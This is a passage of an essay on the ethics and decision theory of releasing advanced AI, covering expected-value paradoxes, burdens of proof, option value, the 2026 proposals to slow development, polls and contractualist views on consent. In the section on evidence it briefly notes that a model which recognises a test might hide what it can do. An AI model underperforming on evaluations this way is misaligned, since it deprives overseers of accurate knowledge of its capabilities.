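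The main objection is that the theory conflicts with the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, that event shouldn't affect the choice between them. Imagine that a government with r(p) = p² must decide whether to release an AI system. There is an 89% chance that the system is too weak to matter, so that the future is worth 70 whether or not anyone releases it. There is a 10% chance that it is powerful and safe, which would make the future worth 100, and a 1% chance that it is powerful and disastrous, which would make it worth 0. Releasing it scores

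0 + 0.99² × 70 + 0.1² × 30 = 68.9,

so the government keeps it locked up and gets 70.

Now suppose someone offers a free test that shows whether the system is powerful. If it is, the chance of success is 10 in 11, and releasing it scores (10/11)² × 100, or about 83, so the government would release it. If the system is weak, releasing it makes no difference. Taking the test would therefore commit the government to the same gamble that it rates below 70 today, so it should be willing to pay to avoid the test. A government that maximised expected utility would score the release at 72.3 from the start and would have no reason to avoid the test.

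Briggs reports two replies from Buchak. A resolute chooser can decide in advance not to release the system, then take the test and stick to her plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will change her mind, so "take the test and still refuse" isn't really open to her, and paying to avoid the test is her best choice. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020), Buchak still maintains, against Briggs and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, that people who choose this way are rational.

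The reply about resolute choosers is more attractive for AI, because nobody wants governments to avoid learning what a system can do. But a government can't easily bind the next one, and a minister who has just learned that a release looks favourable would find it hard to refuse it just to stick to an old plan. The theory works better for choosing one long-term policy than for a series of separate approvals.

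### One in a million times eight billion

A taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses this example to argue that AI companies are taking unacceptable risks. He then asks how small a risk would be acceptable. If releasing a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be

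0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000.

That is a large number of deaths for one product, and it would rise to 10 billion if we counted the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future.

Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths very seriously but doesn't think they settle the matter. Anyone who crosses a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. If the possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by even that tiny chance would give a reason never to cross a street.

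The standard example of this problem is Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom turned into a short story in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. When the man doesn't trust him and refuses, the mugger claims to have magical powers and promises him 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life. The man thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶. The expected gain is 100 happy days, so by expected value he should hand over his wallet. He could reply that the promise becomes less credible as it grows, but this avoids the conclusion only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise rises, which isn't guaranteed.

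*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem doesn't depend on expected value. In its example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. She makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, having given up a certain year for less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

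Any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- **Timidity:** in some cases a slight fall in the probability of a prize outweighs any increase in its size, however large.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

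Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Buchak's weighting doesn't help, because a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in its weight. Putting a ceiling on value avoids this but leads to timidity, with some strange results. For example, if happy lives in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to the ceiling, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value.

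Another idea is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. A forecaster could divide a 5% risk of AI catastrophe into a thousand scenarios of 0.005% each. If she ignored everything below 0.01%, she would ignore the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas suggest adding up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme as the one being considered, then applying the threshold to the total. The 5% risk would then count, but they think this approach still leads to an implausible kind of timidity.

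Vast hopes cause the same problem as vast fears. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism to include sacrifices made to render either an extreme disaster slightly less likely or an extreme good slightly more likely. Bostrom's supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives at a time, so raising the chance of settling it by one in a trillion would be worth at least 10²⁶ lives on average. An enthusiast with any story in which faster AI made settlement slightly more likely could use that figure to dismiss Häggström's 8,000 deaths, and an opponent could answer with a story in which faster AI made it slightly less likely. Neither could show that their own tiny change in probability was the larger one.

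Current estimates of the overall risk are too high for Pascal's mugging to apply. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were among the least worried groups, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is roughly 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. Patients reasonably take a risk of that size seriously before an operation. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a trillion could fairly raise the objection, but she would have to explain why she is so much more confident than the superforecasters.

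Tiny probabilities do appear when one person considers her own contribution. An engineer's year of safety work might lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, which would save 80 lives on average. If 100,000 people did equally useful work, they would together lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Her case differs from the mugger's because her small effect is part of a substantial one. Likewise, a company that calls the risk of one release negligible should consider the total risk if every developer did the same.

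### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't keep values out of the decision to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

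A short calculation shows how it works. Let p be the credence that an AI system is dangerous, L the loss from treating a dangerous system as safe, and G the loss from treating a safe system as dangerous. Treating it as safe has the lower expected loss when p × L is less than (1 − p) × G, which means

p < G / (G + L).

In the example with outcomes worth 100, 70 and 0, wrongly releasing the system loses 70 and wrongly giving it up forever loses 30, so it is enough to be 70% confident that the system is safe. But suppose the alternative to immediate release is a short delay, which lowers the value of the future by 0.7 and gives engineers time to remove any danger. Even a dangerous system would then lead to a future worth 99.3, so wrongly releasing it at once loses 99.3. The limit on p is now 0.7/(0.7 + 99.3), or 0.7%, and the developer needs to be 99.3% confident that the system is safe before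 releasing it without a delay. It makes sense to demand more evidence of safety when a precaution gives up less value.

Values affect how much evidence people need before they act, but they don't change what the evidence shows. Someone who dreads extinction may refuse to accept a 2% risk of it, but she shouldn't report the risk as 20% to get others to refuse too.

Steel says the most common objection to Rudner is that he treats accepting a hypothesis as a way of acting. A scientist could instead report a probability and leave the action to others. This may work for a physicist who studies distant stars, but somebody has to decide whether to release an AI model, and that person can't avoid choosing a standard of evidence. Evaluators also choose one when they describe a risk in words. METR, for example, thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but didn't think the company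 had ruled out misalignment. Both judgements can be right, because ruling something out requires more evidence than thinking it unlikely.

Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show before each release that the risk is small. This is reasonable because developers have the models and most of the evidence about them, and they profit from a release while other people share the danger. If outsiders had to prove that a system was dangerous, a company could make that harder by refusing to let anyone examine it.

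It is less clear what would count as proof. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than one run in a million, a developer would need about three million faultless runs, all typical of how people will use the system. Häggström adds that no set of tests can cover every situation, and that a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. No developer can currently meet a standard of near-certainty, so those who demand it are in effect asking for a ban and should defend their demand as a ban.

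Developers have sometimes gone ahead after admitting that their evidence was incomplete. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, three physicists studied whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable", and the test took place anyway. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, published when the model was released. The report described GPT-4 as "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and called for further research. Both judgements turned out to be right. But the physicists could use a well-tested theory to calculate what would happen, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained model will do.

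The burden of proof should grow with the harm a mistake could cause. A model that only forecasts hurricanes needs much less proof of safety than an agent that can break into other companies' servers. Opponents of AI should meet the same standard. Someone who wants a few months of testing needs only modest evidence of danger, because little is lost if she is wrong. She would need much more evidence to justify banning advanced AI forever, because a mistaken ban could deprive people of cures.

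## Waiting to learn before a choice that cannot be undone

Testing an AI system before release can be worth more than either releasing it or scrapping it, because the developer can still do either once the results are in. Take a system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and say that launching it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 300 if it isn't. Launching now is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 300 = −100,

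and never launching is worth 0. If these were the only choices, the developer should scrap the system. Now suppose that a delay costing 10 leaves time for a test that is always right. The developer launches if the system passes and scraps it if it fails, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40.

Option value is the worth of being able to decide later, with better evidence. Here it is 50 before subtracting the losses from the delay.

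The economists Arrow and Fisher made the classic case for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which was about developing natural areas. People can put off flooding a valley for a reservoir, but they can't undo it. As Syracuse University's Maxwell School summarises the result, irreversible development should go more slowly when people are unsure how much they will value what it destroys.

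The case for waiting depends on irreversibility as much as on uncertainty. If the developer could limit the damage from an unsafe system to 20 by withdrawing it, launching immediately would have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40, the same as waiting for the test. If the damage were any smaller, launching immediately would be better. Companies treat most software this way, releasing it and then fixing problems.

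No real test is always right. Suppose the test passes every safe system but also passes 20% of unsafe ones. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 300 − 10 = 10.

If it passes 30% of unsafe systems, waiting is worth −5, and the developer would do better to scrap the system without testing it. The test has to catch more than about 73% of unsafe systems to be worth the delay. (For a developer who would otherwise launch untested, even −5 is a great improvement on −100.)

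The developer also has to act on the result. If the test is perfect but commercial pressure leads the developer to launch 30% of the systems that fail, waiting is again worth −5. A test helps most when the developer is unsure whether the system is safe. With these values, even a perfect test is worth waiting for only if the chance that the system is unsafe is between about 3% and 90%. Below that range the developer might as well launch without testing, and above it the developer might as well abandon the system.

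### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can also use a new technology in some parts of the economy while it waits to learn whether to use it in others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this "disaster" happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back.

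In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and a sector that has switched then has a 50% chance of being stuck. The yearly harm in a stuck sector is between one and five times its output. A sector should switch when its extra output this year is greater than

μ × λ × η × L,

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if so, η is the chance of being stuck, and L is the present value of everything a stuck sector would lose. At the start, the first three multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

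Each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors where the new technology could do less harm should therefore switch to it first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, every sector should be using it after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, that point comes after almost 60 years.

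In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology can call for slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it, so faster growth enlarges the possible loss. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of what is at stake, so a short delay matters less. The effect is strongest in the most dangerous sectors and reverses in the safest ones, which by their formula should switch after about nine years at the faster growth rate and about 18 at the slower one.

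The 60-year figure depends heavily on the discount rate. The model discounts the future by 4% a year, so harm that grows by 3.8% a year and never ends counts for 500 times its first year's amount. At a discount rate of 5%, it counts for only about 83 times as much, and the most dangerous sectors should switch after about 32 years. The case for going gradually still holds at 5%, but 60 years should not be taken as a recommendation.

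Private firms would move too fast in this model because they bear only part of the harm. For instance, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that damages democracy. A tax on each sector equal to the harm its firms ignore would correct this, but a government would need to know a lot to set it. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the evidence improves, and let firms in other sectors decide for themselves whether to use it.

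The model's most doubtful assumption, when applied to AI, is that people learn equally fast however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors, but that it might also raise the risk. Years without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety when the technology keeps changing, so we could infer little about a superintelligence from twenty safe years with weak models.

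### When to stop waiting

In a simple model where all that matters is humanity's survival, it is worth delaying the launch of AI for as long as the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the yearly risk from the other dangers of waiting. For example, raising the chance from 80% to 84% in a year is a proportional increase of 5%, so waiting is worthwhile if the other dangers are below about 5% a year. Once the chance is 98% and rising by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, waiting makes sense only if they are below about 0.1% a year.

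If the risk of a launch shrinks at a steady rate k, and the background danger is d a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

d / (k + d).

With k at 10% and d at 0.1%, people should launch once the risk falls to about 1%. The system's initial risk affects only how long that takes, which is about 39 years from a starting risk of 50%. If the background danger is instead 1% a year, they should launch after 17 years, at a risk of 9%. The same rule explains the long impersonal waits in the comparison with Bostrom's much shorter ones.

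In this model it is never best to refrain forever, because a danger that never declines eventually kills everyone. But if people can make the world safer without superintelligence, they can wait longer to launch it. Governments might also launch too early. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would accept a 9% risk from launching, even if humanity as a whole should wait until that risk drops to 1%.

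### What waiting can cost

The delay in the invented example lost only 10. If it had lost more than 50, even a perfect test wouldn't have been worth waiting for. Some of the loss from delay is in lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

Delay can also become hard to reverse. A temporary ban may create agencies and interest groups that want to keep it, and the people who knew how to do the work may leave. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, point out that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early and lose the ability to act if they wait too long. They recommend building the capacity to govern AI now, whether or not it turns out to be needed. A pause is easier to defend as a way of keeping options open if it has an end date or a stated test for ending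 it.

Rivals may not wait. If two developers have equally risky systems, this is a poor reason to hurry. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival launches its untested system while the first developer runs a perfect test. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−110) = −35,

which is still better than the −100 from launching immediately. But suppose the first developer's system has a 75% chance of being safe and launching it would stop the rival from launching. Launching now is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × (−110) = −22.5, so the developer should go ahead. The argument from rivalry therefore needs a developer who is right to think its own system safer, and every developer may think that.

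Some faults appear only when many people use a system in ways its makers didn't foresee. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making firms liable for harm after it happens often works better than restricting a technology beforehand. This is a good argument for harms that a company can pay for, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to hold the company liable.

Waiting also helps only if someone learns from it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently by themselves. He writes that studying their alignment then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". His argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that a pause would have been wasted, because governments could have used the time to write laws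 and train inspectors.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers are asking for preparation, not for a slowdown yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

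Option value supports this request more clearly than it supports any particular delay. Preparing sacrifices little compared with slowing down, and people who don't end up needing the tools can leave them unused. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping the race to superintelligence, complained that the letter understates the danger. If experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, "it'd be closed immediately". His objection is about when to use the option, since preparing to slow down later isn't enough if the risk is already as high as he thinks.

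Others wanted to use it soon. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development until safety research caught up. Later that month, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies and their companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Within hours, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

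Rivalry explains why AI companies hadn't already slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Each side does better by pressing on regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. An agreement to slow down would remove much of the reason to hurry if each company could check that the others were complying.

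In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He instead proposes a law that would stop a company from using a much stronger model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

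Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if six generations remain before people lose control, the waits would add only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he should stop, and he thinks the company should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

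The delay may be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added the rule to an existing model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but his own proposal falls well short of that.

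The value of those four months depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk is 10% and research cuts it by a tenth of its current level each year, it would still be just under 9.7% after 126 days and about 8% after two years. To halve the risk in two years, research would have to cut it by about 29% a year. Amodei's hopes for even a two-year delay therefore depend on very productive safety research. He could reply that the waiting period is a first step which an agency could extend, and that he also wants mandatory risk assessments and testing.

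Those tests will help only if they can catch dangerous models and companies act on the results. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but agreeing in a survey is easier than pausing when a company has a finished model and impatient investors.

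In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf doubts that companies will heed evaluators they can send away. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf answers that supervisors work only because the government requires them and can impose fines. He also expects evaluators to want jobs at the companies they inspect, which pay far more. David Sacks, a White House adviser, instead criticizes the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

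Both critics have reason to be suspicious, since rules that Anthropic already follows would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. That is a reason for governments to write the rules and choose the evaluators themselves, but it doesn't show that testing is worthless. Anthropic says it will extend the delay to its next model beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Making a delay depend on results gives it option value, but for now the company that profits from launching also decides what counts as satisfactory.

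## Who bears the risks and who may accept them

Häggström's taxi driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the rising bridge. All three refuse, because saving five minutes isn't worth a 1% risk of death.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. Each hopes to do some good and risks a far greater loss. But the passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The taxi puts four lives at risk instead of eight billion, though GPT-5 could also do much more good than saving five minutes. And Altman hasn't asked the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman a stronger duty to hold back than the driver has. (GPT-5 caused no catastrophe, but a driver who lands safely hasn't shown that the jump was acceptable.)

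This argument is weakest where it relies on the size of the stakes, because the possible gain grows along with the possible loss. A passenger with 40 years left to live has about 21 million minutes to lose, so saving five minutes justifies a risk of at most 1 in 4.2 million. If an AI system would give everyone one extra year of life, the same calculation allows a risk of 1 − 40/41, or about 2.4%. Waiting is also safe for the passengers, but people would keep dying of disease while they waited for advanced AI.

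Permission matters however good the odds are. Suppose a surgeon operates on a woman without asking her, because the operation has a 99% chance of adding 20 years to her life. He wrongs her even if it succeeds, since the risk was hers to accept or refuse. Releasing an AI system could wrong people in the same way, even if it is good for humanity on average.

### A veto for everyone

In medicine, informed consent lets a patient veto her own treatment, even if many other people want her to have it (*Informed Consent*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) explains why this doesn't carry over to projects that affect whole populations. If everyone has a veto, almost nothing can go ahead. If just one person in a million worldwide refused an AI release, there would be 8,000 vetoes. But with anything less than a veto, some people can't opt out, and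 Hansson thinks it is then wrong to call the process informed consent.

Vetoes can also conflict. One person might veto the launch of an AI system while a dying man vetoes the delay, and no decision could respect both. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because each patient decides about her own body.

People don't consent to the risk of an AI catastrophe by using an AI company's products. Even regular users have accepted little more than the risk of a wrong answer. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March, 51% said they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. But 27% said they had never used AI tools, and a catastrophe would harm them too.

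### Which public, and how well informed

Häggström agrees that the medical rule doesn't fit, but he still wants companies to get democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote that none of this existed in 2025.

The United States, where the leading companies are, has about 4% of the world's people. If its voters approved a risky launch, they would also be accepting the risk for the other 96%. Poorer countries have had little say so far. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles, and African and South American countries for none. A treaty would represent more people, though many of them live under governments they didn't choose.

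Voters already impose risks on one another, for example when they elect governments that raise speed limits. This seems acceptable partly because the same people mostly share the benefits and the danger, and can change their minds at the next election. Neither condition clearly holds for superintelligence, and voters could not reverse a decision that led to human extinction.

Voters need to know how far expert estimates of catastrophe differ, what a delay would mean for people who are ill, and who would receive the gains. They don't need to know how to train a model, just as jurors don't need to be pathologists. Voters also need some reason to think about the subject. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which people across parties agreed that the public should decide AI's future instead of Silicon Valley billionaires. But AI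 came last among 13 issues those voters cared about.

### What the polls show about superintelligence

Americans strongly favour rules for advanced AI, but their support for a ban depends on the alternative. The best evidence is AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey that had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. The table compares the results with a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) and two polls about the pace of AI development, reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

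| Source | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% to 66% |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
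| Future of Life Institute | "Immediate pause" on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too quickly, at the right pace, or too slowly | 63%, 19%, 2% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

Voters' support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards rather than no regulation. This may explain why so many people favour an immediate pause in one survey and so few prefer a ban in another. It also fits the finding in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. The 82% figure probably overstates firm opposition, because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement, and this one mentioned no disadvantage.

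Several other poll results need similar care. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, but Sanders and his co-sponsor didn't unveil the bill until 23 September, according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), so voters can only have judged a description of it. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, which doesn't show whether they would accept a government project. Some sponsors have also taken sides. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, and an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry campaigned against, commissioned the poll that Gold reports.

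These polls are much better evidence of refusal than of consent. A patient can refuse an operation without reading the leaflet, but she can give informed consent only if she understands the risks. Only 5% of the people the Future of Life Institute surveyed wanted advanced AI "as quickly as possible", so a company can't plausibly claim that the American public has agreed to a race. But the 66% who preferred mandatory standards to a ban haven't accepted a 2% risk of extinction under those standards, because nobody asked them about one. Around half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected developers to build advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards, but that doesn't mean they accepted it.

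### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, which offers a standard for judging actions without a vote or a veto. It holds that an action is right if we can justify it to each person under principles that nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. Contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and don't add complaints together, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one person's death.

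Contractualists disagree about how to assess risk. *Ex ante* contractualists judge an action by each person's prospects before anyone knows whom it will harm, so a small risk of death gives a person only a small complaint against it. *Ex post* contractualists judge the action by its expected outcome and count the full harm to whoever will suffer it, even if nobody can yet identify that person.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out. A virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines:

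- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- **Vaccine 3** saves 999,000 children unharmed and is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names the doctors know.

If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. That makes it a better prospect for every child than Vaccine 1, so the doctors can later tell any bereaved parents that they chose what was best for their child at the time. They couldn't say this to the parents of the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 was sure to fail. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first and Vaccine 3 last. An ex post contractualist would choose Vaccine 1 over both, because about 1,000 children would die with either of them.

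Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to not knowing who would be harmed. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes a bystander choose whether he shoots one hostage dead or slightly disfigures the other 25. If the bystander can see that Zeta would die, contractualists agree that she must save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who would die. If disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain kills the one and 9.52 if he disfigures the others. On the ex ante view, the bystander should therefore let one person die to spare the rest a minor injury.

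The ex post view has the opposite fault of forbidding too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. About ten of them will probably be injured, and each will have a stronger complaint than any passenger who would lose a holiday, so the ex post view would ban air travel. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that a strict refusal to add up harms would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

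A further problem is that neither view explains what seems especially wrong with risking extinction. A separate 2% risk of death for each of eight billion people and a 2% chance that all of them die together both give 160 million expected deaths, and the ex ante view treats them alike. The ex post view, as Endörfer states it, counts a harm in full only if someone is almost certain to suffer it. It would therefore forbid the separate risks but might discount the shared one, since there is a 98% chance that nobody dies. Most people would think the shared risk at least as bad.

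### When some gain and everyone shares the danger

Suppose that everyone has 40 years left to live and that launching an AI system has a 2% chance of killing everyone immediately. If it succeeds, the tenth of humanity living in the developer's country gain ten years each, and everyone else gains 0.2 years. With the launch, people in the developer's country can expect 0.98 × 50 = 49 more years, and everyone else can expect 0.98 × 40.2 = 39.4. Average life expectancy rises by about four months, but nine people in ten lose about seven months.

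Surprisingly, ex ante contractualism would permit this launch. Without the launch, each person in the favoured tenth would miss out on nine expected years of life, which is a stronger complaint than the others' loss of seven months. If the favoured tenth were already rich and gained only money, the others would have the stronger complaint. The verdict can therefore depend on whether the concentrated gains are medical treatments or profits.

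People may also object to how others treat them, apart from what they expect to lose. Endörfer explains that contractualists can count such objections. Outsiders could easily reject a principle that let a company risk their lives, without asking them, to benefit its customers.

Compensation helps with some of these complaints. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling debris. If the arm is worth $1 million, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it is worth $1, and on the ex ante view Jeb has no clear claim to more than that. Endörfer calls this callous and thinks we owe Jeb compensation for the injury he actually suffers. AI companies could similarly pay people who lose their jobs or suffer from a cyberattack. Nobody can be compensated after extinction, so compensation for that risk has to come beforehand or from a successful launch.

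Sharing the gains can put the launch in everyone's interest. If everyone shared the extra years equally, through free treatment or part-ownership of the company, each person would gain 1.18 years on success. Each could then expect 0.98 × 41.18 = 40.4 years, compared with 40 without the launch. This removes the complaint about unfair shares, provided that someone can make the developer keep its promise once it has superintelligence. But it doesn't supply consent, just as the taxi driver's passengers could still refuse if offered $100 each.

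### People who would die waiting

A man with incurable cancer could object that nobody asked him about a delay in AI, and Frick's theory gives him a powerful argument. In one of Frick's examples, a mine owner can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner who will otherwise die, or cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. The second option would save two lives on average, but Frick thinks the owner should rescue Jones, because someone facing certain death has a stronger complaint than someone facing a small risk.

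If AI were certain to cure the man with cancer, the same reasoning would let a developer expose eight billion people to a 2% risk of death for his sake alone. Frick accepts that his theory goes too far even when 1,000 other miners bear the risk and 20 are expected to die, and he adds a concern for people's overall well-being. Tomi Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people instead of certain harm to a few. If the number of people affected matters, it also matters that millions of people are in this man's position.

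He didn't consent to the delay, but that doesn't give him a veto over it. He may accept a dangerous experimental drug because the risk is his own, but he can't accept a risk of extinction on his neighbours' behalf. A delay also leaves him with an illness that nobody gave him, while a launch would create a new danger for everyone. If a government delays advanced AI, he can fairly demand that it have good evidence that the delay will make AI safer, end the delay as soon as it stops helping, and allow the use of safer AI against his disease in the meantime.

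### Excited for oneself and worried for others

In the invented example, someone in the favoured tenth can expect nine more years of life, while most people stand to lose from the launch. Excitement about her prospects and worry about theirs can both be fitting, because the two feelings are about different people. Her excitement doesn't entitle her to accept the risk for anyone else.

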